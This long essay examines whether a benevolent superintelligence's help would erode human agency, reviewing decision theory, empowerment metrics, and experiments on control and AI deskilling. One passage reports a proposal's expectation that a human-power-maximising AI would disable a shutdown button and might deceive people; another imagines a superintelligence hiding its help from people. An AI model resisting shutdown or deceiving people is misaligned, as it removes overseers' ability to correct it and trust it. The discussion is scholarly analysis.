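Executives at other companies objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

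On the day the Axios report appeared, Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Society, he wrote, should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reported that Amodei also complained that rival executives "repeat slogans" about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its original story.

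Williams (2026) disputed Amodei's denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, arguing that readers could reasonably infer from Amodei's own writing that he supported a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic had been much more explicit.

Under Amodei's distinction, setting background rules would count as governing. A superintelligence that decided how fast everyone's bones heal would exercise more power than any parliament has had, however much good it did. By the principle he stated, it would need authority from the people to do this. Presumably it would also need to keep that authority over time, which favours rules that people can amend.

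Others in the industry doubt that people will get to choose. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, spoke at Harvard in October against what he called a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people in the industry share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, agrees that most AI companies and their leaders know a handover is unwanted, but thinks they have nothing better to offer. He considers every alternative he has seen either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence.

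## When an outcome depends on a person's own choices

People will want their own efforts to make a difference, whoever sets the rules they live under. An outcome depends on a person's choices to the extent that it would have been different if she had chosen differently. A powerful helper makes this hard to judge, because the helper might also have acted differently if she had made another choice.

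### The $250 gift

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that predicts you will earn $999,750 without its help. It wants you to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives you $250, and you go on to earn the rest. On one view, you made 99.975 per cent of the money yourself. On another, your work did not affect the outcome, because the AI would have given you the whole million if you had done none.

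The disagreement is easier to follow if we compare three policies the AI might have.

| The AI's policy | You end up with, if you work | You end up with, if you idle | Difference your work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top you up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Give you $250 whatever you do | $1,000,000 | $250 | $999,750 |
| Give you $1,000,000 whatever you do | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

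If you work, you can't tell the first policy from the second, because you receive $250 and finish with a million dollars under both. Under the third policy the AI gives you 4,000 times as much, yet your work matters exactly as much as it does under the second. Anyone who holds the second view must therefore say that an AI can interfere less by giving you a million dollars than by giving you $250, and Yudkowsky accepts this.

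He then considers an AI that gives you $1,000,000 because it wants you to finish with exactly $1,999,750. On the second view, this gift is objectionable, even though the amount is the same and you end up equally rich. This worries a defender of the first view, because it seems to mean that a friendly AI could do the right thing and still wrong you by deciding in the wrong way. A reader of the essay suggested a simpler description, that what matters is what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less hard. This seems right. An AI with an exact target would have given you nearly two million dollars if you had idled. That is true of the AI even if you never idle, just as a bridge can be too weak to hold a heavy lorry even if none ever crosses it.

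### What would have happened if you had idled

A good reply for the first view is that your million depended on your work, because the AI gave you $250 and left, and if you had then stayed in bed, you would have had only $250. On the second view, if you had been going to stay in bed, the AI would have foreseen it and given you more.

Philosophers have argued about the same question in Newcomb's problem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. You can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking only the closed box, whatever is in it. But people who take only the closed box nearly always leave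 with $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

Those who recommend taking both boxes hold the prediction fixed. They imagine the world exactly as it is up to the moment you act and change only the act, as Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* explains. The first view treats the $250 the same way. Yudkowsky takes one box. He favours a theory, also described in *Newcomb's Problem*, that you should decide as though you were choosing the output of your own decision procedure. The predictor has worked out that output in advance, so the output affects both the prediction and what you do. By this reasoning, if you decided to idle, the AI would already have given you the million.

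People who reason in these two ways would fare differently under the top-up policy if they knew about it. Someone who holds the gift fixed will see that work can earn her another $999,750, so she will work, and the AI will foresee this and give her $250. Someone who reasons like Yudkowsky will see that she gets a million dollars either way. Unless she enjoys the work, she will idle, and the AI will foresee this and give her the full amount, so she will end up as rich as the first person without spending her life working.

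The two sides can agree about what to do before the prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise in which a rational person would try to become someone who takes one box, even if taking both is the rational act once the boxes are full. Similarly, someone who holds the first view can accept that becoming a hard worker before the AI makes its forecast won't make you richer. But a superintelligence could make its forecast before you were born, and then the two sides would disagree throughout your life about whether work could make you richer.

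*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal way to ask both questions. In one example, a worker decides whether to go to university and an automated system decides whether to hire her. We can ask what would happen if somebody forced her to go to university once the system had settled its hiring policy, or if she went only when a lottery selected her and the system could adjust to that. *Discovering Agents* (2022) explains that agents can adapt to a "pre-policy" change because they know about it before they choose their policies, but a "post-policy" change comes too late for them to adapt. For the $250 gift, the first view corresponds to the post-policy question and the second to the pre-policy one.

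Both questions have correct answers, so the dispute is about which answer matters. The first answer is more useful to someone lying in bed with $250 already in her account. But someone deciding whether she would like to live under such an AI needs the second, because the AI will respond to whatever kind of person she becomes.

We have to specify an outcome before we can say how much it depends on you. Another reader argued that even under the top-up policy your future depends strongly on you, since you either work and earn riches or idle and receive them. That is true of your life as a whole, because your days would be quite different, and you might learn a trade if you worked but not if you idled. Only your final wealth would be the same either way.

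### A general rule can have the same effect

A superintelligence could announce that it will top up everyone's lifetime earnings to $1,000,000. This rule is general, stable and easy to understand. But anyone who would otherwise earn less than a million could work for forty years without becoming any richer. A rule can therefore have the form Yudkowsky wanted and still stop people's choices from affecting their wealth.

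Governments face a similar choice. If a state tops up everyone's income to a guaranteed minimum, poor people lose a dollar of benefit for every dollar they earn. One reader of *Free to Optimize* preferred an unconditional income, which people would keep no matter how much they earned. The AI could also choose a policy in between. If it paid half of any shortfall below $1,000,000, you would have $999,875 if you worked and $500,000 if you idled. You would keep half the benefit of your work, and nobody would be poor.

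The harm a top-up rule does depends on where the AI sets the line. Someone who could earn $3 million still has a strong reason to work, and a line at $10,000 would affect few people much. The rule would do the most harm if the line were just above what most people can earn, which is where a generous AI might set it.

Fast healing, the example of a good rule in the mountain town, also makes some outcomes depend less on people's choices. Suppose a careful climber has a 2 per cent chance of breaking a bone each year and a careless one 20 per cent. If bones take 60 days to heal, the careful climber loses 1.2 days a year on average and the careless one loses 12, so being careful saves nearly 11 days. If bones heal in a day, being careful saves about four hours, a reduction of more than 98 per cent.

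Few climbers would complain, because hardly anyone wants a long convalescence to depend on her own choices. Climbers do want other things to depend on their choices, such as whether they become good at climbing, and these may depend on them more than before, since a single unlucky fracture no longer ends a career. An outcome can also depend too much on a choice, as when a climber dies because she tied one knot badly. The reader who suggested looking at what the AI would have done also thought that differences in outcomes should be in proportion to differences in actions. By that standard, both the top-up and the fatal knot are bad.

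### Two measures

The simplest measure of dependence is the difference effort makes to someone's chance of success. Suppose a climber has a 0.8 chance of reaching a summit if she trains and a 0.1 chance if she doesn't. Her effort makes a difference of 0.7.

A rescuer now carries to the top 95 per cent of the climbers who would have failed. This raises a climber's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.99 if she trains and from 0.1 to 0.955 if she doesn't, so the difference that training makes falls from 0.7 to 0.035. In general, rescuing some share of the climbers who would have failed reduces the difference by the same share. If the superintelligence instead gives everyone better ropes and boots, the chance rises to 0.95 for people who train. The equipment doesn't help people who haven't learned to use it, so the difference grows to 0.85.

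Another measure is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the greatest amount of information that a person's actions could carry about what happens next. Someone who can reliably reach any of four valleys has two bits of empowerment, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to identify one valley out of four. If every path led to the same valley, she would have none. When results are uncertain, her empowerment is between zero and two bits.

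| | Chance of success with training | Chance without | Difference | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 bits |
| Rescuer | 0.99 | 0.955 | 0.035 | 0.009 bits |
| Better tools | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.62 bits |

The two measures rank the three cases in the same order, but the rescuer gives everyone the best chance of success. Choosing tools over the rescuer lowers that chance by four percentage points for people who train and by 85.5 points for people who don't. A superintelligence that cared only about the difference between the two groups could increase it by making sure that untrained climbers always failed. Dependence is therefore a bad thing to maximise on its own, though a large fall in it should still count as a loss.

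Another weakness of empowerment is that it ignores how much the outcomes differ. If the AI topped up idlers to $999,999 and workers to $1,000,000, your choice to work or idle would still carry one bit of information about your final wealth, even though it changed that wealth by only a dollar.

### AI that aims at human power

Some researchers have proposed measures of this kind as goals for AI systems. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argued that doing what people intend isn't enough, so an AI needs a separate goal of preserving their agency. An AI can influence what people intend, and people are easiest to satisfy when they want few things. In their simulations, an AI whose influence on people's values was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences could still change those values drastically.

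Mitelut and colleagues also ask whether people would still have true causal agency if an AI predicted and pre-empted most of their actions. They suggest that correctly predicting more than, say, 30 per cent of someone's choices might count as pre-empting her agency. That threshold seems much too low. A friend can predict most of what you order in restaurants without reducing your agency, and, as Nesov argued, a decision can remain yours even if a superintelligence foresees it. The $250 example suggests that prediction starts to undermine agency when the AI uses it to cancel the effects of the choice.

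*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant trained with empowerment as its goal. The assistant learns to complete a passage only as far as the text remains predictable, which leaves the programmer free to concentrate on design decisions. This division of labour is sensible because her choices would have made little difference to the predictable text.

The most developed proposal is in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). Heitzig and Potham wanted an AI that helps people without guessing what they want. For each goal a person might have, the AI estimates the probability that she would achieve it if she had it, given how the AI itself will behave. It measures her power in bits by squaring these probabilities, adding them up, and taking the base-2 logarithm. Someone who can achieve any one of eight goals for certain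 has three bits of power. Squaring favours reliability, so a choice between two certain results is worth one bit, but a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, is worth none.

Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid, where a locked door separated a person from the square she wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square that was. In all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way. The grid is a very simple world, but the robot behaved much as Yudkowsky hoped a superintelligence would, by improving the person's situation and then leaving her to use it.

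The climber example shows a problem with this measure. Suppose she might want either to reach the summit or to stay off it, and trains only if she wants to reach it. Without help she has 0.54 bits of power, and better tools raise this to 0.78. A rescuer who carries people up whether or not they want to go reduces it to slightly below zero. But a rescuer who carries up only those who want to go raises it to 0.84, more than the tools do, even though training still makes almost no difference to whether she gets there. By this measure, an AI that granted every wish would give people enormous power, because what happened would depend entirely on what they wanted, even if their own abilities hardly mattered.

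People who dislike being rescued may therefore have either of two complaints. They may have lost control of their lives, like a woman who wants to stay at home and finds herself on a summit. Or they may have got the outcome they wanted without achieving it themselves, like a woman who wanted to reach the summit by her own skill but was taken there. One could count "reaching the summit unaided" as a separate goal in the sum, but it would be one of a great many, and an AI might sacrifice it to make several others easier.

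In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Heitzig and Potham say that an AI maximising empowerment would offer people as many options as possible, whereas one using their measure would stop before people became too confused to choose well. Their formula still offers more options than many people would want. A person whose choices are moderately reliable, with a score of 3 on their scale, would get about 19 options and pick the one she wanted only about 53 per cent of the time.

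Heitzig and Potham also prove that, under certain assumptions, an AI that can bind itself to a policy in advance will do at least as well, and usually better, by committing to the policy it would have followed anyway. People can then plan around it. The proof assumes a single, perfectly rational person, and goals that don't concern whether the AI commits itself. The result gives an AI that cares about human power a reason to be predictable. But the policy may be full of exceptions and personal favours, so the result doesn't support general rules in particular.

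Such an AI might also be reluctant to leave. Heitzig and Potham expect that it would usually let people pause it but would disable any button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose the power its help gives them. Yudkowsky hoped that the superintelligence would eventually vanish, but this one would have a reason to stay for as long as it was useful. Heitzig and Potham suggest having it assume a small risk that it will start to act at random, or even against people's power, so that it has a reason to prepare people to manage without it.

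Adding up power across a population causes more problems. Giving Ana control over who may climb the mountain would increase her power but reduce Ben's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) is named for this kind of problem. Heitzig and Potham chose a formula under which no increase in one person's power can make up for taking away another person's last choice between two options. This protects Ben from losing all choice, but it doesn't prevent every bad trade. They also admit that their AI might deceive people about how others will behave if the false beliefs helped those people achieve more of their goals.

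### Help that is never needed

Suppose a superintelligence would carry a climber to the summit if she failed to reach it herself. She trains, climbs well and gets there without help. She would have reached the top either way, so by the first measure her success didn't depend on her. Yet it seems unfair to say that she achieved less than an identical climber who had no such backup.

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, described a similar case to show that people can be responsible for what they do even if they couldn't have done anything else. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. If he sees that Jones is about to decide against it, he will force him, perhaps with a threat, a potion or direct control of his brain. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt thinks Jones deserves exactly as much praise or blame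 as he would if Black had never existed. He also says of Jones, "What action he performs is not up to him."

The climber's position is similar. She deserves full credit for the climb because the AI played no part in it, even though whether she ended the day on the summit was not up to her. Both can be true because credit depends on what actually happened, while whether the outcome was up to her depends on what would have happened if she had chosen differently. The AI leaves her more freedom than Black leaves Jones, since it guarantees only the result and she can still decide not to try.

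Frankfurt notes that a machine, or even natural forces, could take Black's place. If a wide ledge just below a climbing route would catch every fall, a climber's survival would depend on her no more than if a superintelligence were ready to catch her. People don't usually resent ledges, so if they resent the superintelligence, it must be partly for other reasons, such as its ability to change its mind.

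The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin distinguishes two kinds of intervener in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*. A conditional intervener acts once you begin to do the wrong thing, like a locked door that stops you only if you try to leave. A counterfactual intervener acts earlier, on a prediction, so that you never begin. A superintelligence that catches falling climbers is a conditional intervener, and the AI that gives you $250 is closer to a counterfactual one.

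Vihvelin argues that someone who would intervene if necessary, but doesn't, takes no abilities away. In her story, she always bets on heads and you always bet on tails. Each morning her friend Black predicts how that evening's coin will land. If he foresees tails, he rigs the coin to land heads. If he foresees heads, he leaves it alone. In that case the toss is fair, so you lose fairly and the coin could have landed tails, even though it never does.

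She seems right about each fair toss. But she also says that you would be crazy to keep playing, and that matters more to anyone choosing how to live. You can learn very little about the game from a single fair toss. Similarly, a climber can truthfully say of each summit, "I reached it by my own ability and could have failed." But under this superintelligence, a life of training will not get the climber to more summits than a life of idleness.

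Whether that is a real loss depends on what the help guarantees. If the superintelligence only prevents deaths, and returns fallen climbers to the foot of the mountain, a climber's chance of reaching the summit is still 0.8 if she trains and 0.1 if she doesn't. Her survival no longer depends on her, which is a loss for the few climbers who value risking their lives, but for everyone else the summit is as hard to reach as before.

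## What experiments show about control and unearned help

Psychologists and economists have measured what happens when outcomes stop depending on what an animal or a person does, and what people will give up to stay in control. Most of their experiments compare having control with lacking it. They help to show whether a climber loses anything when her training makes no difference. They don't show whether a superintelligence should help through rules or case by case, because a fixed rule can take away control as completely as an individual decision. The closest comparison between rules and case-by-case help comes from video games that secretly adjust their difficulty.

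### Shocks that nobody can stop

The most famous of these experiments followed the accidental discovery that dogs given inescapable electric shocks later failed to escape other shocks, although they only had to jump over a low hurdle. In 1967 Martin Seligman and Steven Maier tested whether the shocks themselves or the lack of control caused this. Dogs in one group could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group was paired with a dog in the first and received the same shocks, but its own panel did nothing. A third group received no shocks. When all the dogs later faced the hurdle, six of the eight in the second group almost never escaped, while the dogs that had been able to stop the shocks learned to escape as well as those that had never been shocked.

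Seligman and Maier called this learned helplessness. They argued that a dog notices how likely a shock is to stop when the dog acts and when it doesn't. If the two chances are equal, the dog learns that nothing it does matters, and expects the same elsewhere. People can react similarly. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) describe an earlier experiment in which some people could turn off a loud noise by pressing a button and others could not. When given a new device that would stop the noise, those who'd had no control tended to sit and put up with the noise.

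This theory should worry anyone who wants a superintelligence to guarantee people's success. If the harm comes from learning that actions make no difference, good things that arrive whatever people do should make them passive too. Seligman and Maier predicted that free food would make it harder for an animal to learn to obtain food later.

In 2016, however, Maier and Seligman reversed their theory of learned helplessness. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) reviews the rat experiments that led to the change. Prolonged shock by itself makes rats passive and fearful, by strongly activating cells in the brainstem. If a rat can end the shocks by turning a wheel, a region at the front of its brain detects this and quiets those cells. When experimenters silenced the frontal region, rats still turned the wheel, but having control no longer protected them. When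 experimenters activated the region in rats that had no control, those rats later escaped normally.

On the revised theory, bad events do the damage and control protects against it. A climber whose success is guaranteed faces no series of shocks, so the theory gives no reason to expect her to become helpless. She might still miss some useful preparation. Rats that had control over shocks at 35 days old coped better with uncontrollable ones 56 days later, so someone who had never overcome a difficulty might cope badly with the first one that the superintelligence left to her. But these experiments are weak evidence for a prediction about whole human lives, because control did not protect female rats, although they turned the wheel as well as males did, and the effects of uncontrollable shock usually fade within three days.

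The experiments also don't support rules over discretion, because a dog whose panel did nothing would have had just as little control if the shocks had come on a predictable schedule.

### Food and money that arrive anyway

Experiments with unearned rewards are closer to benevolent help. In 1972 Engberg and colleagues trained some pigeons to press a treadle for grain, gave others grain whatever they did, and gave a third group none. They then put all the birds in a box where a key lit up before grain arrived. The birds that had worked for grain began pecking the key soonest, and those that had received it free began last. Engberg and colleagues called this "learned laziness", with a question mark. The doubt was justified, because in the second stage grain arrived whether or not a bird pecked, so birds lost nothing by not pecking.

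In 2020 Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini published a survey of Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, and the difference showed no sign of fading, though the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. This is some evidence that a windfall doesn't have to spoil a person's life.

But a lottery prize resembles the AI that gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do, so the survey can't show how people would fare under an AI that tops them up to a fixed sum. It also doesn't compare rules with personal favours, since a lottery prize is about as impersonal as a gift can be.

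### Animals that work for their food

*Free to Optimize* mentions a claim Yudkowsky had read in a commentary on the evolution of morality, that other things being equal, animals would rather reward themselves than be rewarded by "caretaking organisms". The commentary cited the Premack principle, and Yudkowsky suspected a mistake. The principle is indeed a different claim, that an activity an animal does often can be used to reward one it does rarely, as when a child may go out to play after finishing her vegetables.

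Findings from other research do resemble the claim. In the 1960s a researcher named Jensen found that rats would work for food even when identical food was freely available nearby. Psychologists call this contrafreeloading. *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage* lists about twenty other species that do it, including pigs, giraffes, chimpanzees, crows and Siamese fighting fish. In one zoo study described in *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo*, maned wolves got half their diet by searching for food scattered among plants, although they could have eaten from a tray.

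Not all animals prefer to work for food when they could eat for free. Delgado, Han and Bain (2021) report in *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food* that cats prefer food they don't have to work for. *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference* reports that pet dogs are willing to work for food but don't prefer to. *Food Grinding Behavior* notes that hunger also makes animals less inclined to work when free food is available.

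One explanation is that animals work to learn where they might find food in future. *Working for food is related to range use in free-range broiler chickens* describes gerbils that preferred the harder source when the food was hidden but took the easier one when they could see both. If this explanation is right, animals should lose interest in working once their food supply is completely predictable, and a superintelligence could make it that predictable. Even then, people might keep the urge to explore long after they had stopped needing it, as they have kept a taste for sugar.

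The claim Yudkowsky quoted is therefore about half right. Many animals will do some work for food they could get without effort, especially when they aren't hungry. But people supply both kinds of food in these experiments, so the animals are only choosing between effort and ease, and nobody has shown that they mind having a caretaker.

### What people will pay for control

*The Control Premium*, a working paper by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), tested whether people would accept a lower chance of winning money in order to rely on themselves. Its 108 participants were mostly students at the University of Delaware. In the main version, each participant looked briefly at questions from her own quiz and from a partner's, and estimated the chance that each of them would answer correctly. She then chose repeatedly between a bet that paid $20 if she got one of her questions right and a bet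 that paid $20 if her partner got one of his right. The experimenters compared her choices with her estimates to see when she accepted worse odds to bet on herself.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) report that participants would have bet on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time if they had only wanted to maximise their expected earnings, but actually did so 64.9 per cent of the time. The gap was smaller in the working paper, where the figures were 56.3 and 59.9 per cent. In both versions, the average participant would give up between 8 and 15 per cent of her expected winnings from the bet, or roughly a dollar, to keep control.

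Individuals varied widely around the average. On the working paper's more cautious estimate, 45 of the 69 people whose choices followed a consistent pattern would pay nothing for control, 18 would pay something, and six would pay to avoid it. People clearly favoured themselves when the two chances were within ten percentage points of each other, but nearly always took the better bet when the gap was more than twenty points.

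This is a problem for defenders of rules, because a superintelligence would usually be more than twenty points better than the person it was helping. The 8 to 15 per cent should not be extended to such cases, even though on an income of $50,000 it would come to $4,000 to $7,500 a year, close to the $5,000 that rules might cost each resident of the mountain town. A student's willingness to give up a dollar on a quiz is very weak evidence of what she would risk her life for. Higher stakes might also make control matter more to her, since she may care a great deal who chooses her career even if she doesn't care who answers a logic puzzle.

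In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) asked people how much effort a partner would have to promise before they would hand over a decision. Later, the same people put a price on two gambles, one equivalent to keeping the decision and the other to handing it over. Most had insisted on terms that made the gamble from handing it over worth more to them than the gamble from keeping it. The difference measures how much they valued making the decision themselves.

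A small amount of control may satisfy people. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites research in which people would use an algorithm that forecast much better than they did only if they could slightly alter its forecasts. A climber might accept a lot of help as long as she had some say in it.

Newer experiments let people delegate to AI. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each person played one game with an AI adviser that suggested trades, one with an AI that commented on the player's own proposals, and one with an AI that could take over and trade for them. All three used the same model, which bargained better than people did. The adviser was the most popular, preferred by 44 per cent of participants, while only 19 per cent preferred the AI that could trade for them. Yet groups gained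 significantly more only when they had access to the AI that could trade for them. People with an adviser tended to change or ignore its good suggestions.

People in the bargaining experiment may have valued control, but they may also have doubted that the AI was better than they were. Owens and colleagues could separate these motives because they had asked people to estimate the odds, but the bargaining experiment doesn't distinguish between them. Someone who doubts today's AI might delegate much more to a superintelligence with a long record of being right.

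People may also keep a task because they like doing it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) calls this the "experiential value" of an activity and suggests that AI should take over the tedious parts and leave people the rest. A climber who enjoys finding her own route has this reason to refuse even an excellent guide. These experiments all test whether people want to act for themselves, and none offers a choice between a helper that follows fixed rules and one that uses its judgement.

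### Skill and persistence after help from AI

Yudkowsky also worried that reliable help would weaken people's motivation to use their own strength. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested this in three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 people (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026). Some participants solved problems with a chatbot that would give them the answer if they asked. The experimenters then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip a problem and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so skipping was a fair sign of giving up.

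| Task | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overestimates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants could pass that test by copying from the AI. The second experiment fixed this with an unaided pretest. The gap shrank, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be chance. Unaided performance fell in all three experiments, so that result is firmer than the one on skipping. Nobody knows how long the fall lasts, because participants used the AI for only about ten minutes and took the test immediately afterwards.

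How people use the help seems to matter. In the second experiment, participants who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial that avoided this problem through random assignment. Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand high-school students an ordinary chatbot, a version that offered hints, or no AI for their mathematics practice. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered scores on a later unaided exam by 17 per cent. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127 per cent and did no detectable harm in the exam.

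Other trials have found no harm, or even a benefit. Fan describes one by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an AI assistant raised their unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports no sign of harm when people answered follow-up questions without the AI, and a modest improvement among less educated participants.

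Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study, using 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students, which estimated that starting to use AI raised homework scores and lowered closed-book exam scores. It also cites a study of colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4 per cent. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the study included only 19 doctors, that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures of the doctors' skill did not fall significantly.

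Participants in the chatbot trials always had control, since they could ignore the AI, but many of them missed out on practice. Fixed rules can have the same effect. A chatbot that gives anyone the answer on request follows a rule that is general, stable and easy to understand. Similarly, if broken bones always healed in a day, climbers might never bother to learn how to fall safely.

A helper that attends to the individual may preserve skill better than one that follows general rules. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Sebastian Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people practise fractions and then take a test without AI. Some participants earned ten points for a correct answer of their own, but only one if they had asked the AI for the complete solution. This general rule had no detectable effect. Others saw personal feedback on how much they relied on the AI and what that meant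 for their learning. The feedback roughly halved their odds of asking for a complete answer and raised their odds of success in the test by about half. The points may have been too weak an incentive, but the experiment doesn't support the idea that impersonal rules protect people's abilities better than individual attention does.

The harm in these trials also comes partly from the AI's limitations as a teacher. A superintelligence could work out who needed a hint and who would learn more from being left alone. Lost skill also matters most if the helper is going to leave, as Yudkowsky hoped it would. If it stayed for ever, people who couldn't manage without it would have lost skills they might value, but the loss would not endanger them.

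### Games that secretly help

Some video games adjust their difficulty to a player's performance without telling the player. This is hidden intervention on a small scale, and designers can compare it with a game whose rules are fixed and the same for everyone.

In 2005 Robin Hunicke tested a system that slipped extra supplies to struggling players in a modified version of the shooting game *Half-Life*. These players died less often and generally didn't notice the help. In 2017 Su Xue and colleagues at the games company Electronic Arts reported a much larger test in a mobile puzzle game. Their system estimated how likely a player was to give up after each success or failure, and chose the difficulty of the next attempt to keep her playing as long as possible. People played up to 9 per cent more than with the ordinary game, and spending didn't change.

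Players who unknowingly received case-by-case help played more than those under fixed rules. This appears to support case-by-case help, but people also play more when a game is merely hard to put down, and the company was trying to hold their attention. Players were not asked in either test whether they would still be proud of winning if they learned that the game had let them win. Many would surely mind learning this, because beating a difficult level is the main reason to play it.

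A superintelligence could hide its help far better than a game can, and for a whole lifetime. It could also learn exactly how much failure each person needs in order to feel that her successes are her own. She would then try hard, persist, and report that she was in control of her life. Experimenters look for harm in this kind of behaviour and these reports, so they would find nothing wrong even if her choices made no difference.

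## Whether people could understand the rules

A player can't learn the rules of a game that secretly adjusts to her. Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to give people rules they could learn and use for their own purposes. But a reader of *Free to Optimize* suspected that any rules good enough to deliver what people value would be too complicated for them to use.

Physicists can state the laws of nature briefly because those laws concern things like mass and electric charge. People care about health, fairness and friendship, which are very hard to define in such terms. A rule that prevented injuries, for example, would have to distinguish a surgeon's cut from a mugger's. The reader thought that rules like this might "effectively require intelligence", so people would be living in a world run by an alien but fairly friendly mind. He suggested that the superintelligence should perhaps at least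 seem like a person, because human brains are well adapted to reasoning about people.

Yudkowsky replied that simplicity for people is what matters. A computer program that reproduced a judge's decisions would be far longer than one that applied Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism, yet most people find the judge easier to predict. He added that people need to understand only the rules, not the process that produced them, and the reader accepted this.

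The reply is right about where the rules come from. But if the superintelligence rejects every rule that people couldn't understand, the remaining rules may prevent fewer deaths.

### Nobody can be killed

One of the most attractive rules is that nobody can be killed. A child could learn it, and everyone would usually agree on what it meant. If a robber fired at a shopkeeper, for example, the bullet would stop.

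In other cases, the superintelligence would have to judge whether an act counts as killing. In 1985, the British climber Simon Yates was roped to his partner, Joe Simpson, in the Peruvian Andes when Simpson went over an edge and began slowly dragging Yates after him. Yates cut the rope, and Simpson fell into a crevasse but survived. If cutting the rope in such a situation counts as killing, the superintelligence has to prevent it, and both climbers may die. It must also decide whether a doctor kills a patient by turning off a ventilator at the patient's request, and whether a factory owner kills anyone when smoke from the factory shortens a million lives by a day each.

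The superintelligence could avoid these judgements by choosing a purely physical rule. Suppose nothing moving faster than 50 metres a second could break human skin. This would stop bullets, no matter who fired them or why, but murderers could still stab, poison or drown people. If it lowered the limit enough to stop someone from slowly cutting a throat, surgeons couldn't operate either.

A more ambitious rule might need fewer distinctions. If human bodies recovered from every injury and illness, the superintelligence wouldn't have to decide which deaths were killings. But a climber pinned under a boulder might then suffer for years, and some people would want to be able to die. Any exception would need its own definition.

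But people can sometimes predict a judgement. If the superintelligence used the word "kill" as most people do, they could foresee what it would do in clear cases by asking themselves whether they would call an act killing. So people might not feel that they were living under an alien mind, even though the reader was right that this rule takes intelligence to apply. They would be unsure only in borderline cases, but these include many decisions in hospitals, where families would have every reason to plead with the superintelligence.

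### Reading the law in a month

Yudkowsky thought that modern legal systems fail almost completely at being understandable, because nobody can know all the rules, let alone plan by them. He suggested a constitutional requirement that one person be able to read the complete law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night. Someone who read for the other 16 hours a day at 250 words a minute would get through 7.2 million words in 30 days, about nine times the length of the King James Bible.

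*Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (2020) gives the length of federal legislation in two countries, in units roughly equivalent to words. The reading times below are based on the same rate of 240,000 words a day.

| | Length in 1994 | Days to read | Length in 2018 | Days to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.0 million | 58 | 21.2 million | 88 |
| Germany | 4.5 million | 19 | 7.4 million | 31 |

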